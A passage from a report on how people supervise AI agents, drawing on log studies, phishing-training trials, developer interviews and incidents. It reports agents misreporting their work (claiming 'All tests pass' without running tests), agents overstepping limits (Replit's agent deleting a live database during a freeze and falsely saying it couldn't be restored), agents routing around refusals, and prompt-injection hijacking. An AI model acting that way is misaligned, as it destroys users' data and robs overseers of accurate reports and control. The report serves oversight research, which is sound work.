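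With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. Participants could also use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. The green ticks would still be useful to an attacker, who can influence which ones the supervisor sees if software builds the checklist from what a hijacked agent reports.

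### What agents leave out of their summaries

Many supervisors read less than any of these displays shows and rely on the agent's closing message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such messages with automatic records of almost 356,000 agent actions from 5,851 coding sessions in the SWE-chat collection.

On average, the message mentioned about 1 action in 11. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave each message to an AI model and asked it to work out what kinds of action the agent had taken, such as reading, writing or running commands. The model scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

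A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical message made four claims. A summary can reasonably leave out most actions, but a supervisor needs to know whether it includes the few that could do serious harm. About 0.3% of the actions were commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. The study doesn't report whether agents mentioned these commands more often than other actions.

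A short summary isn't a useful warning sign either. Messages were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

The comparison with the agents' plans is more worrying. An agent's closing message tended to match what it had done if it had followed its stated plan, but tended to resemble the plan if it had departed from it. A supervisor who approved the plan and later read the message could therefore find that the two agreed even when the agent had done something else. The measure is crude because it sorts everything into six types of action and most messages contain only a few claims. It also doesn't show that the messages were false, only that they described a sequence of actions closer to the plan.

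Some claims had no support in the log. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching test files without running a test. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think the agents may have been describing the state the work was supposed to reach as if someone had confirmed it, rather than making the claims up.

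The researchers hoped to measure how common unsupported claims are by having an AI model compare each claim with the log, but the model's judgements didn't match a person's closely enough. In a sample of 99 claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, the person found support for 36 and the model for 66. The two agreed on only 56% of the claims, so the researchers drew no conclusion about the overall rate. The model's errors mostly favoured the agent, which is a reason to be careful about asking one AI model to check another's report.

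Claims about results deserve the most suspicion, because they are what a busy supervisor wants to hear and they made up about a third of all claims. They can also be quick to check. To check a claim that all tests pass, she can search the log for the command that ran them, without reading the other 58 actions.

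## Trials of training: phishing, automation failures and AI agents

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of whether supervisors trained to detect hijacked agents catch more of them than untrained supervisors do. In the nearest experiments, participants promised to be more careful after a simulated attack or improved after feedback, but none of those experiments had an untrained group. Poonsiriwong and colleagues did include an untrained group, and their briefing on a chatbot's manipulative tactics brought no clear benefit.

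Employers therefore have to draw on evidence from related fields, and the best of it comes from phishing. Researchers have randomly assigned thousands of employees to training or no training, then sent them fake attacks during ordinary work. Like an agent's supervisor, those employees were busy with something else and didn't know when an attack would come.

Agent training is harder than phishing training because employees can see a phishing email but usually can't see the text that hijacks an agent. However, most office workers have heard about phishing for years and few have ever seen a prompt injection, so they have more to learn from agent training.

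### Learning how AI systems fail

There is some evidence that people can learn from attacks on language models. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied the records of Tensor Trust, an online game. Each player wrote instructions for a model guarding a virtual bank account, and tried to break into other players' accounts by sending text to the models guarding them. Players could read every attack on their own account.

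Account owners who returned within a week of a successful attack changed their defence 78% of the time. Similar attacks then succeeded 24.5 percentage points less often, relative to attacks on other players. The fall is large, although the attacks were not randomly assigned. The players had an easier job than a supervisor, because the game showed them that they had been robbed and which text was responsible.

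Victims also learned to attack. Within a week, they used 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them against someone else, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks they hadn't received. Chen and colleagues suggest that security tools describe an attack's technique without giving its full text. That seems sensible for courses too, although the game, unlike an office, rewarded theft.

General lessons about a model's weaknesses can make people worse at predicting its errors. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tested whether people who had learned a language model's failure patterns could better predict which questions it would get wrong. Their predictions improved in 10 subject areas and got worse in 4. A supervisor who learns that hijacked agents send odd emails may watch an agent less closely when it sends none.

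### The trial at UC San Diego Health

The most informative phishing trial ran at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, from January to October 2023. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed the results for 19,789 employees in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). The centre sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, using ten different emails in all.

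It randomly divided the staff into five groups of about 3,950. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page. The page was either static text or an interactive exercise, and its advice was either general or about the email that had just fooled the reader. In the fifth group, those who clicked saw an error page that didn't mention phishing.

People in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. The choice of email made far more difference.

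| Simulated email | Untrained group clicked | Four training groups clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

The average understates the page's effect on people who saw it, because only those who clicked were shown it. After the first month 9.7% of staff had clicked at least once, and after the eighth 56% had. If about a third of a training group had seen a page by the time of a typical test, and the page made no difference to the rest, the reduction among those who had seen it would be around 5 points. Even with that reduction, about a quarter of them would still click on the vacation email.

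Most people spent little time on the training material, with more than half of all visits lasting under 10 seconds. People closed 37% to 51% of the pages immediately, depending on the version, and completed the training in only 24% of visits.

People who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who had opened one without finishing. Ho and colleagues think the exercise may have taught them something, because if the finishers were simply more careful people, those who finished the static page should have done better too, and they didn't. But finishing the static page took only a click at the bottom, while finishing the exercise meant answering every question, so the people who finished the exercise were probably more conscientious. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the exercise or this selection explains the result.

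The centre also required a general security course every year. Staff who had completed it within the past month clicked about as often as staff who were overdue. Since everyone had to take the course, the comparison can't rule out a benefit that never fades. Such a lasting benefit seems unlikely, because Ho and colleagues cite earlier studies in which improvements on security quizzes disappeared within one to five months.

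### What repeat clickers reveal

Other research suggests that a training page can make people more likely to click on phishing emails. *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 simulated phishing campaigns covering 19,341 employees at a university between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email and seen its training page clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't clicked.

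Most of that gap exists because some people click more than others to begin with. Hydari and colleagues used two statistical methods to remove such differences, and estimate that a click followed by a training page raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They attribute the increase to people learning from the friendly page that clicking has no consequences. People who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were, if anything, slightly more likely to click again than those who dismissed it.

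This wasn't a randomised trial, and everyone who clicked saw a page, so we can't tell what those people would have done if they had seen nothing after clicking. UC San Diego Health had a group that saw nothing, and its trained staff did slightly better than its untrained staff. The university's result is therefore weak evidence that training does harm, but it is a good reason not to treat repeat clickers as proof that a course has failed.

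The most useful finding is that the effect of a click varied with what the page contained. When a page had none of the features that Hydari and colleagues recorded, a click raised the chance of another by 6.2 percentage points. The increase was 1.3 points when the page explained the emotion or mental shortcut that the email had exploited, and 0.1 points, effectively zero, when it also urged people to report suspicious emails and showed them how. Pages that marked up the suspicious parts of the email, a common teaching method, did slightly worse than pages that didn't.

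The university hadn't assigned these features at random either. It used the emotional explanation only after emails that appealed to curiosity, and people were less likely to repeat a mistake after those emails anyway. Some of the explanation's apparent benefit may be due to the emails.

The increase in clicking also depended on how closely the next email resembled the previous one. It was 4.1 points when the two shared no persuasive tactics and 11.1 points when they used exactly the same ones. If supervisors of agents behave similarly, someone who has approved one malicious payment may be especially likely to approve another like it, even after a lesson.

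A study without a control group can also make a course look more effective than it is. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 related companies, who had to complete a short lesson whenever they failed a phishing test. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. But the emails changed from month to month, and the share of recipients fooled by each one ranged from zero to 36%. Without an untrained group for comparison, we can't tell how much of the fall was due to easier emails.

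Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who failed once never failed again, and conclude that feedback works. But chance alone would produce roughly the same result. If every employee had a 5.1% chance of failing each of ten tests and nobody learned anything, 78% of those who failed would fail only once.

### A better result from a reminder

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, found a clearer benefit in a randomised trial at a Swiss company. They sent 4,554 employees three simulated phishing emails over six weeks, and counted a failure only when an employee entered login details on the fake website.

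Some groups saw a training page immediately after failing. Some received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. One group got neither, and its members never learned that they had failed.

| After a failure | People who failed at least once | Of those, failed two tests | Of those, failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 of 510 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
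| Training page | 151 of 500 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 of 529 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 143 of 522 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The drop from 7.9% to 0.7% is the difference between 10 people and 1. Across all the emails sent, the group shown the training page failed at least as many tests as the group given no training, because more of its members failed a first test before they had seen any training. The page also made no significant difference to how many people clicked, which is what the trial at UC San Diego Health measured, so the two trials' results are closer than their headline figures suggest.

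The warning email contained no lesson about spotting phishing, yet it worked at least as well as the training page. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from the reminder that attacks happen. In interviews, even people who had failed several tests said the training told them nothing new. The warning may also have worked through fear, since the manager got a copy, but the training page carried no such threat and produced a similar result for people who might have failed all three tests.

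Timing probably helped, because the tests were only a few weeks apart and earlier research that Lain and colleagues cite found that the effect of a phishing exercise lasts about 10 to 30 days. Delivering the training a day later worked as well as delivering it immediately. Offering a box of chocolates for reporting a test email didn't help, and compulsory training brought no significant improvement among people who had failed twice.

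Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, came close to testing whether the training pages failed only because nobody read them. They randomly assigned employees of a US financial technology company to a video lecture with a quiz, the same lecture plus interactive exercises, or no training until the trial was over. Training was compulsory, and the analysis covered only the 12,511 people who completed their part. Each person then received one simulated phishing email within three months. Neither course significantly changed how often people clicked or reported the email. Click rates were 7% for emails that were easy to spot and 15% for hard ones.

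The untrained group had only 462 people, because the company wanted nearly everyone trained. With a group that small, the trial would probably have missed any reduction smaller than about 4 percentage points, including one the size of UC San Diego Health's. The comparison between the two courses is much stronger, because each had about 6,000 people. It suggests that practice with realistic examples adds little to a lecture, at least for a threat that people already know about.

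Small studies in classrooms and laboratories tend to be more encouraging. In a pilot described in *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026), people who took a tailored course scored 93 on average, compared with 85 after a commercial course and 82 with no training. But volunteers in such studies come to learn and then take a test they know about, whereas people at work have to remember the lesson weeks later while doing something else.

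### Practising on failures

Phishing courses mostly tell people about attacks. Another approach lets people experience an automated system going wrong. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested this on 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. During training, the aid gave half of them a few wrong diagnoses, while the other half were only told that it could be wrong.

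Participants who had seen the aid fail went on to check more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses, though still not all of it. When the aid eventually gave a false diagnosis, those who followed it tended to be the ones who had checked least. So experiencing a failure changed behaviour more than a warning did, but a study of 24 people in one laboratory is weak support for a company-wide programme.

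Users of the aid could check a diagnosis by calling up the readings behind it and seeing whether they fitted. A manager can check a ranking of candidates in a similar way by opening the top candidate's CV, but a supervisor who sees only "Allow this command?" can't call up any information behind the request. Failure training probably needs a display that lets people check what the automation tells them.

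Seeing failures can also lead people to use a system less without checking it any better. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people made diagrams with an AI tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used the tool less. The researchers expected errors on easy tasks to reduce use more than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference. An employer might welcome reduced use if the agent is unreliable, but would gain little if a training exercise led staff to abandon a good one.

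The effect of a single training session also wears off. Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence that a visible failure made people more careful, though the effect seemed to fade after one success. Airports address this by continuing the training during routine screening. In threat image projection, software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know which images the software has altered. After she flags or clears the bag, the software reveals the artificial threat and shows whether she caught it.

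The method addresses several problems that theory predicts for supervisors of agents. It makes targets less rare, tells people about misses they would otherwise never discover, and measures each person's hit rate. It is harder to establish whether the method improves detection of real bombs, because there are too few of them to count. In the laboratory, Wolfe's group tried similar bursts of practice, which raised both detection and false alarms.

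An employer could copy the method by occasionally showing supervisors a fake request, as Anthropic's test did, and blocking it if they approved. If the supervisor of 10,000 actions a week saw ten fake hijackings in addition to the one real one, harmful requests would be about 0.11% of what she sees. That is still in the range where Airport Scanner players missed most illegal items. She would need about 100 fakes a week to reach 1%. If software handled the routine actions and she reviewed only the 200 that send money or data out of the company, two fakes a week would be enough.

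Threat image projection works because the stored images resemble what a real attacker would carry, and everything the screener needs is on the screen. But attackers can reword a prompt injection endlessly, and many hijackings leave nothing unusual in the request. If all the fakes are commands to delete a folder, supervisors will learn to look for deleted folders. An agent's supervisor, unlike a screener, also has other work to do and may resent being tested in the middle of it.

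*TrainShield* (Pizzenti, Tipaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that interrupts people with a warning when they visit a suspicious page or are about to send something like a card number, then gives them a short quiz written by a language model. People in a preliminary study found it useful, but the study didn't test whether they behaved more safely. The designers accept false alarms because they see each one as a chance to learn. But supervisors who already have to approve too many harmless requests are more likely to learn to ignore the warnings.

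### What a course could teach

A course for supervisors could start with the few concrete signs of manipulation listed below. No trial has tested a list like this, and each sign can also have an innocent cause, so there will be false alarms.

| Sign | An attack or failure it could expose | A harmless action that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| A recipient the user didn't ask for | The mail agent sends personal details to a stranger | An agent copies a new colleague into a thread |
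| A wider scope than the task needs | The secretary agent puts a patient's heart surgery in a flight booking | An agent opens a second folder to find a missing file |
| A new tool or software package | The coding agent recommends a malicious package | An agent installs a well-known library |
| An instruction that came from a document | An email tells the assistant that it has authority to fetch employee profiles | A colleague's email asks for a report by Friday |

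The last sign is the closest to the cause of a hijacking and the hardest to see. A supervisor can recognise it only if the screen shows where the agent got the idea for an action, and an ordinary approval prompt doesn't. The recruiting agent's false ranking and the ride-booking agent's inflated fare show none of the four signs. To catch results like those, a course would have to teach supervisors the habit of checking one decisive fact independently of the agent.

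Supervisors also need to know what to do after they notice something suspicious. They should generally pause the agent first, because an unnecessary pause usually delays the work by a few minutes, while waiting too long can allow serious damage. Some tasks are dangerous to interrupt, such as moving a database, so the course should name them.

The supervisor should then preserve the evidence and not rely on the agent's own explanation. She should keep the log and the documents the agent read, and send them to a named person in the security team, who can find out which other people's agents have read the same file. The supervisor can't do that from her own screen.

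Rozema and Davis examined simulated phishing emails, counting each email sent to one of three groups as a case. In 36% to 55% of cases, someone reported the email before any colleague in the same group had clicked on it. The same planted document can be used to attack many agents, so one supervisor who reports it could protect colleagues who noticed nothing. But the training in that trial didn't significantly increase reporting, even though the interactive version had people practise using the report button.

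### Suspicion or procedure

The case for teaching staff about prompt injection comes partly from companies that sell such training. Bizcommunity's *Prompt injection emerges as AI's new phishing threat* quotes Anna Collard of KnowBe4, a security training company, who calls prompt injection phishing for AI and wants employees to learn that "data is the new code". The slogan is good for teaching because it corrects the natural assumption that a document can only inform an agent and never direct it. The article adds that awareness alone is unlikely to be enough. It reports that security experts increasingly favour automatic filters on what reaches an AI system, and the other recommendations it lists include tighter limits on what AI tools can access.

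KnowBe4, which has an obvious interest in whether training works, supplied the annual course at UC San Diego Health, where recent completion made no detectable difference to phishing failures. That result doesn't show whether training about AI agents would help. The employees in Lain and colleagues' study already knew what phishing was, so a lesson could mainly remind them. But a recruiter may never have heard that a CV can contain invisible instructions, and a ten-minute lesson could tell her. She might then be suspicious of a strange ranking or, more usefully, ask the IT department for a tool that strips out hidden text.

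In *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*, Zeltser, a security executive, argues against teaching general suspicion. He writes mainly about AI tools that sway employees' decisions, and treats hijacked agents as one case. He says people can't stay sceptical of a tool they use all day, and that they trust it because it has helped them many times, whereas a phishing email starts without that trust. Telling them to be careful, he argues, repeats security departments' mistake of telling staff to be suspicious of links they had to click to do their jobs.

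He would teach people when to ask for help. If a tool recommends something outside normal limits, or suggests getting round a process, the employee should contact security without debating the point with the tool. His other three measures don't train the supervisor to spot anything:

- The company should require human confirmation for payments, permission changes and data exports, in a form the agent can't bypass.
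- Its logs should record what the agent recommended. Otherwise an investigator sees only that an employee approved a payment.
- Its security exercises should include AI tools, and should measure whether people reported odd behaviour and not whether they "fell for it".

The phishing evidence supports part of this. In Hydari and colleagues' data, the pages that told people how to report did better than those that only pointed out clues. General suspicion also leads to false alarms, which hit rates don't measure. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on who falls for phishing, describes an experiment in which people who expected worse consequences from an attack labelled more emails as phishing, including more legitimate ones.

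But people start a procedure only when they notice that something is outside normal limits, and most of Li and colleagues' participants didn't notice. "Contact security if the agent emails a new address outside the company" is a usable rule because a busy person can apply it with little judgement. Software can apply it too, without getting tired, so the more precise a rule is, the less reason there is to give it to a person. That leaves training to cover the cases that need knowledge of the business, such as whether this supplier normally asks for payment on a Friday.

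### A trial that would settle it

A company with a few hundred employees who supervise agents could test whether training works by randomly assigning them to a course or none, then presenting each of them with a simulated hijacking during ordinary work some weeks later. Staff would know that such tests happen but not when, and managers would promise not to punish failures.

Software would simulate a hijacking by changing what the supervisor sees, because the best models now resist most real attempts. It would block any harmful action she approved. Half of the tests should include a visible sign of manipulation, such as a stranger's address. The other half should present a wrong result, such as a false ranking, with no visible sign. The software would correct these results before anyone relied on them. Some attacks should be of a kind the course never mentioned, because real attackers will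 also use methods it doesn't cover.

The number of people depends on how large an improvement the company wants to detect. Suppose untrained supervisors catch 13.6% of the hijackings, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, and the course is worth its cost if it raises that to 25%. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size, and a 5% chance of a false positive if there is none, a standard approximation is

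people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates. It gives 184, and a slightly more exact version gives 187, so about 190 people per group would do. If a quarter of them might leave before the final test, the company should start with about 250.

A trial of that size could show whether training nearly doubles detection, but it would probably miss a small benefit. If agent training improved hit rates by only 1.7 percentage points, the difference found at UC San Diego Health, the company would need about 6,700 people per group to detect it.

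Counting false alarms is essential and fairly easy, because every ordinary request during the trial is a chance to raise one. Suppose untrained supervisors stop 3% of harmless actions, as ordinary users of Claude Code do. If the course raises the hit rate from 13.6% to 25% and the false-alarm rate stays at 3%, then d′, which measures how well people tell hijacked agents from normal ones, rises from 0.8 to 1.2. If the false-alarm rate also rises, to about 7%, d′ stays at 0.8 and the course has only made people more suspicious. At 10,000 actions a week, that would add about 400 needless stops.

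Lain and colleagues' result is a reason to add a third group that gets no course, only a monthly one-line reminder that agents can be hijacked. If the reminder does as well as the course, the company can skip the course and save everyone's time. But detecting a difference between the two might take many more people. If the rates were 20% and 25%, for example, it would take about 1,100 per group.

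The company should test everyone again after three and six months, with new attacks and no further lessons. It should withhold feedback after the first test, because telling people that they missed a hijacking also trains them and would spoil the comparison. If the benefit has gone by the third month, an annual course would leave supervisors no better than untrained people for most of the year.

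## Logs, interviews and incidents from real use

Records of ordinary work are currently the best evidence of how people supervise agents outside of tests. The largest records come from Claude Code. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. In 25% of interactive sessions, the user had turned the prompts off from the start.

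### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic accepts that most permission prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but thinks such a high approval rate means that many users click by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate can't show it. If 1 action in 10,000 were harmful, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.99% of requests, which is more than Claude Code's users approve.

The share of requests that a supervisor refuses depends on the base rate p:

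refusal rate = p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful and supervisors wrongly refuse 3% of the harmless ones, a supervisor who catches every harmful action refuses 3.01% of all requests, and one who catches none refuses 3.00%. So you can learn almost nothing from an approval rate about whether a supervisor would stop an attack. Users also refuse many commands for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the command being wrong or unnecessary.

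A change in the rate is a little more informative. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code, so refusals fell from 7 in 100 to 3. Meanwhile, more users were telling the agent to stop asking about certain commands. If those commands were mostly routine, the remaining requests should have been riskier, and people should have refused a larger share of them. Refusals may have fallen because agents now propose fewer bad commands, or because people read the requests less carefully.

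The 39% figure for plans shows that Claude Code's users do refuse some proposals. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely than single requests, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to work out who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Someone who has left the choice of commands to the agent has few reasons to refuse one. Rejecting a plan may also just mean asking for a different version, which takes little effort before the work has begun.

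A plan also covers many actions, so comparing one plan with one command exaggerates the difference in refusal rates. If users refuse each command independently 3% of the time, a task with 16 prompts has a 39% chance of at least one refusal, the same as the refusal rate for a plan. To find out whether people check plans more carefully than commands, researchers would have to plant faults in both.

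### Switching the prompts off

The 97% covers only the requests that still reach a person. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. About 5% of users allowed every command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete a folder. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

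A broad permission rule can be sensible when an agent works in a closed environment, where it can do little damage. Three of the developers whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed paid less attention to prompts in that setting. Anthropic's figures don't separate users in closed environments from people who gave an agent the same freedom on a machine full of customer data. Rules also stay in force after the task that prompted them, so someone who allows Python for one task may also be allowing whatever Python program a hijacked agent writes a month later.

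Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model rated the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with approval by an automatic check.

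The first number is evidence that serious harm gets past people at work, though allow-rules may have let some of it through without a prompt. The comparison is weaker evidence because it leaves out every session that the systems didn't flag. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, serious harm among the flagged sessions would amount to 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automatic ones, so automatic mode would have the higher rate instead. Users also chose which mode to work in, and may have chosen differently for risky tasks.

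### Approving less and interrupting more

People change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by the number of sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and those with 750 did so more than 40% of the time. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

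Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action in advance and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. It acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so new users started out approving each action whatever their preference.

The data also has a selection problem. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the report came out in February must have averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have supervised it differently from the beginning. Both trends are also averages over many sessions, so they are consistent with either a user who turns off approvals and then watches closely or one who interrupts mainly in the sessions where approvals are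 still on.

The reasons for interrupting suggest that people were mostly watching the quality and speed of the work. An AI model sorted 500,000 interruptions into groups, of which these were the most common:

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
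| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

Some of the corrections may have stopped something dangerous, but danger doesn't appear as a common reason of its own.

Whether interrupting an agent is better supervision than approving each step depends on how quickly the harm happens. If an agent spends 20 minutes building the wrong feature, a user who checks after five minutes and redirects it has done better than one who approved every step without noticing the mistake. If the agent deletes a database, an interruption comes too late. An approval prompt would have given the user a chance to refuse, although Anthropic's paid testers seldom did. Users also need a visible sign of trouble to know when to interrupt, and a hijacked agent that otherwise does good work may never give one.

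So a company could let experienced staff skip most approvals but still require them for actions that nobody can undo. These may be few enough for a person to review properly. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's business customers had built, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, the company whose agents take 10,000 actions a week would have 80 to review. The estimate is rough, because an AI model classified each action from its context and couldn't always distinguish real work from tests.

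The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. This helps when the agent is unsure what the user wants, but a hijacked agent that has mistaken a planted note for a genuine instruction may not be unsure, so it may not ask.

### What developers check and what they skip

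Logs record what people clicked but not what they were thinking, so two groups of researchers asked people directly. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people who develop software with agents, then surveyed 115. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft.

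In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Interviewees blamed repetition and deadlines. One said that clicking every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". Another said they had three hours to deliver something, so they tested that the code worked and shipped it without reading any of it.

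Most people still paid more attention to riskier requests. About 77% looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% looked harder at unexpected requests. For 98%, letting an agent read was more acceptable than letting it do other things.

That is a reasonable way to prevent accidents, but it can miss attacks. An agent picks up planted instructions by reading them, and it has to read private data before leaking it. Only 26% of respondents said they watched which files the agent read.

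Respondents could choose more than one way of supervising an agent:

| When | What they did | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Set limits in advance | 51% |
| During the run | Interrupted, redirected or stopped the agent when necessary | 69% |
| During the run | Reviewed changes step by step | 31% |
| During the run | Let the agent work with little monitoring | 40% |
| After the run | Checked the finished result | 52% |

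The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run taking unusually long. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 69% who said they interrupted agents, because people can interrupt an agent without watching it continuously. The interviews also took place about a year earlier, and the developers mostly gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. When they did find an agent making a mistake mid-run, their attempts to correct it often failed. One developer found it better to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

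They put more work in before the run. Some kept a file of standing instructions or a list of things the agent must never delete. They drafted plans with the agent and argued with it about them, or wrote the most important piece of code themselves. They also split large jobs into small tasks that they could test separately, so that each mistake would affect less code and be easier to find.

Preparation of this kind doesn't require anyone to stay alert for hours. If software blocks every deletion on the list, the protection holds however tired the developer is, but a list that the model only reads as text works only when the model follows it.

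After the run, the developers relied on shortcuts. They trusted the agent's plan as a record of what it did, and passing tests as proof of correct code. They also skimmed for anything that looked odd and deferred to the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month before. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Comparing the agents' answers could catch a random mistake, but two agents that read the same forged guide could easily make the same recommendation.

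Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Reviewing unfamiliar code is slow, and each time the agent fixes a problem it may change something else, so the developer has to review everything again. Some people still reviewed everything. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on what that person said about it.

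Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several of an agent's requests while debugging with it. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Agents often look for another route when a person blocks one, and usually that is helpful. But it casts doubt on counting refusals as successes in experiments or logs, because the agent may then have done the same harm another way. Salerno and colleagues want products to let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

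People probably overstate how well they supervise their agents. In the survey, 73% believed they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain it to a researcher, described partial or no understanding. The participants were also volunteers who worked in software, where tests and backups make mistakes easier to find and undo. A recruiter or an accountant who supervises an agent may not have tests or backups.

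### Incidents and what they leave out

Public incident reports have the opposite bias, because they cover the times when supervision failed. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from a company that sells data security, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. New reports keep appearing, such as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, about the alleged deletion of 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

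A list of incidents can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble or how many companies kept quiet about damage. It also leaves out disasters that supervisors prevented, since these rarely make the news. Successful hijackings are probably missing too, because victims may not notice a skilful one. Agent errors caused all three incidents below, with no sign of an attacker. The incidents can still show which part of supervision failed.

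### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no changes without explicit permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

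The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) collected Lemkin's posts, which suggest that he did not see the agent delete his database and discovered the loss when he returned to work. On 17 July he had called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. By 19 July he had found the database gone, and the agent had told him it was impossible to restore. He tried the platform's rollback function anyway, and it worked.

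A stop button would not have helped Lemkin, because he wasn't watching. The freeze was meant to protect the database while he was away, but it was only an instruction to the agent. When he tried another freeze on 20 July, the agent broke it within seconds, and he concluded that the platform had no way to enforce one. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, which would protect the live data even if an agent ignored its instructions.

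The agent's false statement about the rollback could have made the damage permanent. Lemkin told Fortune that in future he would challenge such a claim. A training course could easily teach that habit, because the supervisor already knows something has gone wrong and only has to ask someone other than the agent whether the data can be recovered.

### OpenClaw, February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was watching when her agent went wrong. Her job was to keep AI systems acting as people intend, so she knew more about the risks than most users. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she explains that this had worked well on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the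 agent's memory, and the compression removed her instruction to wait.

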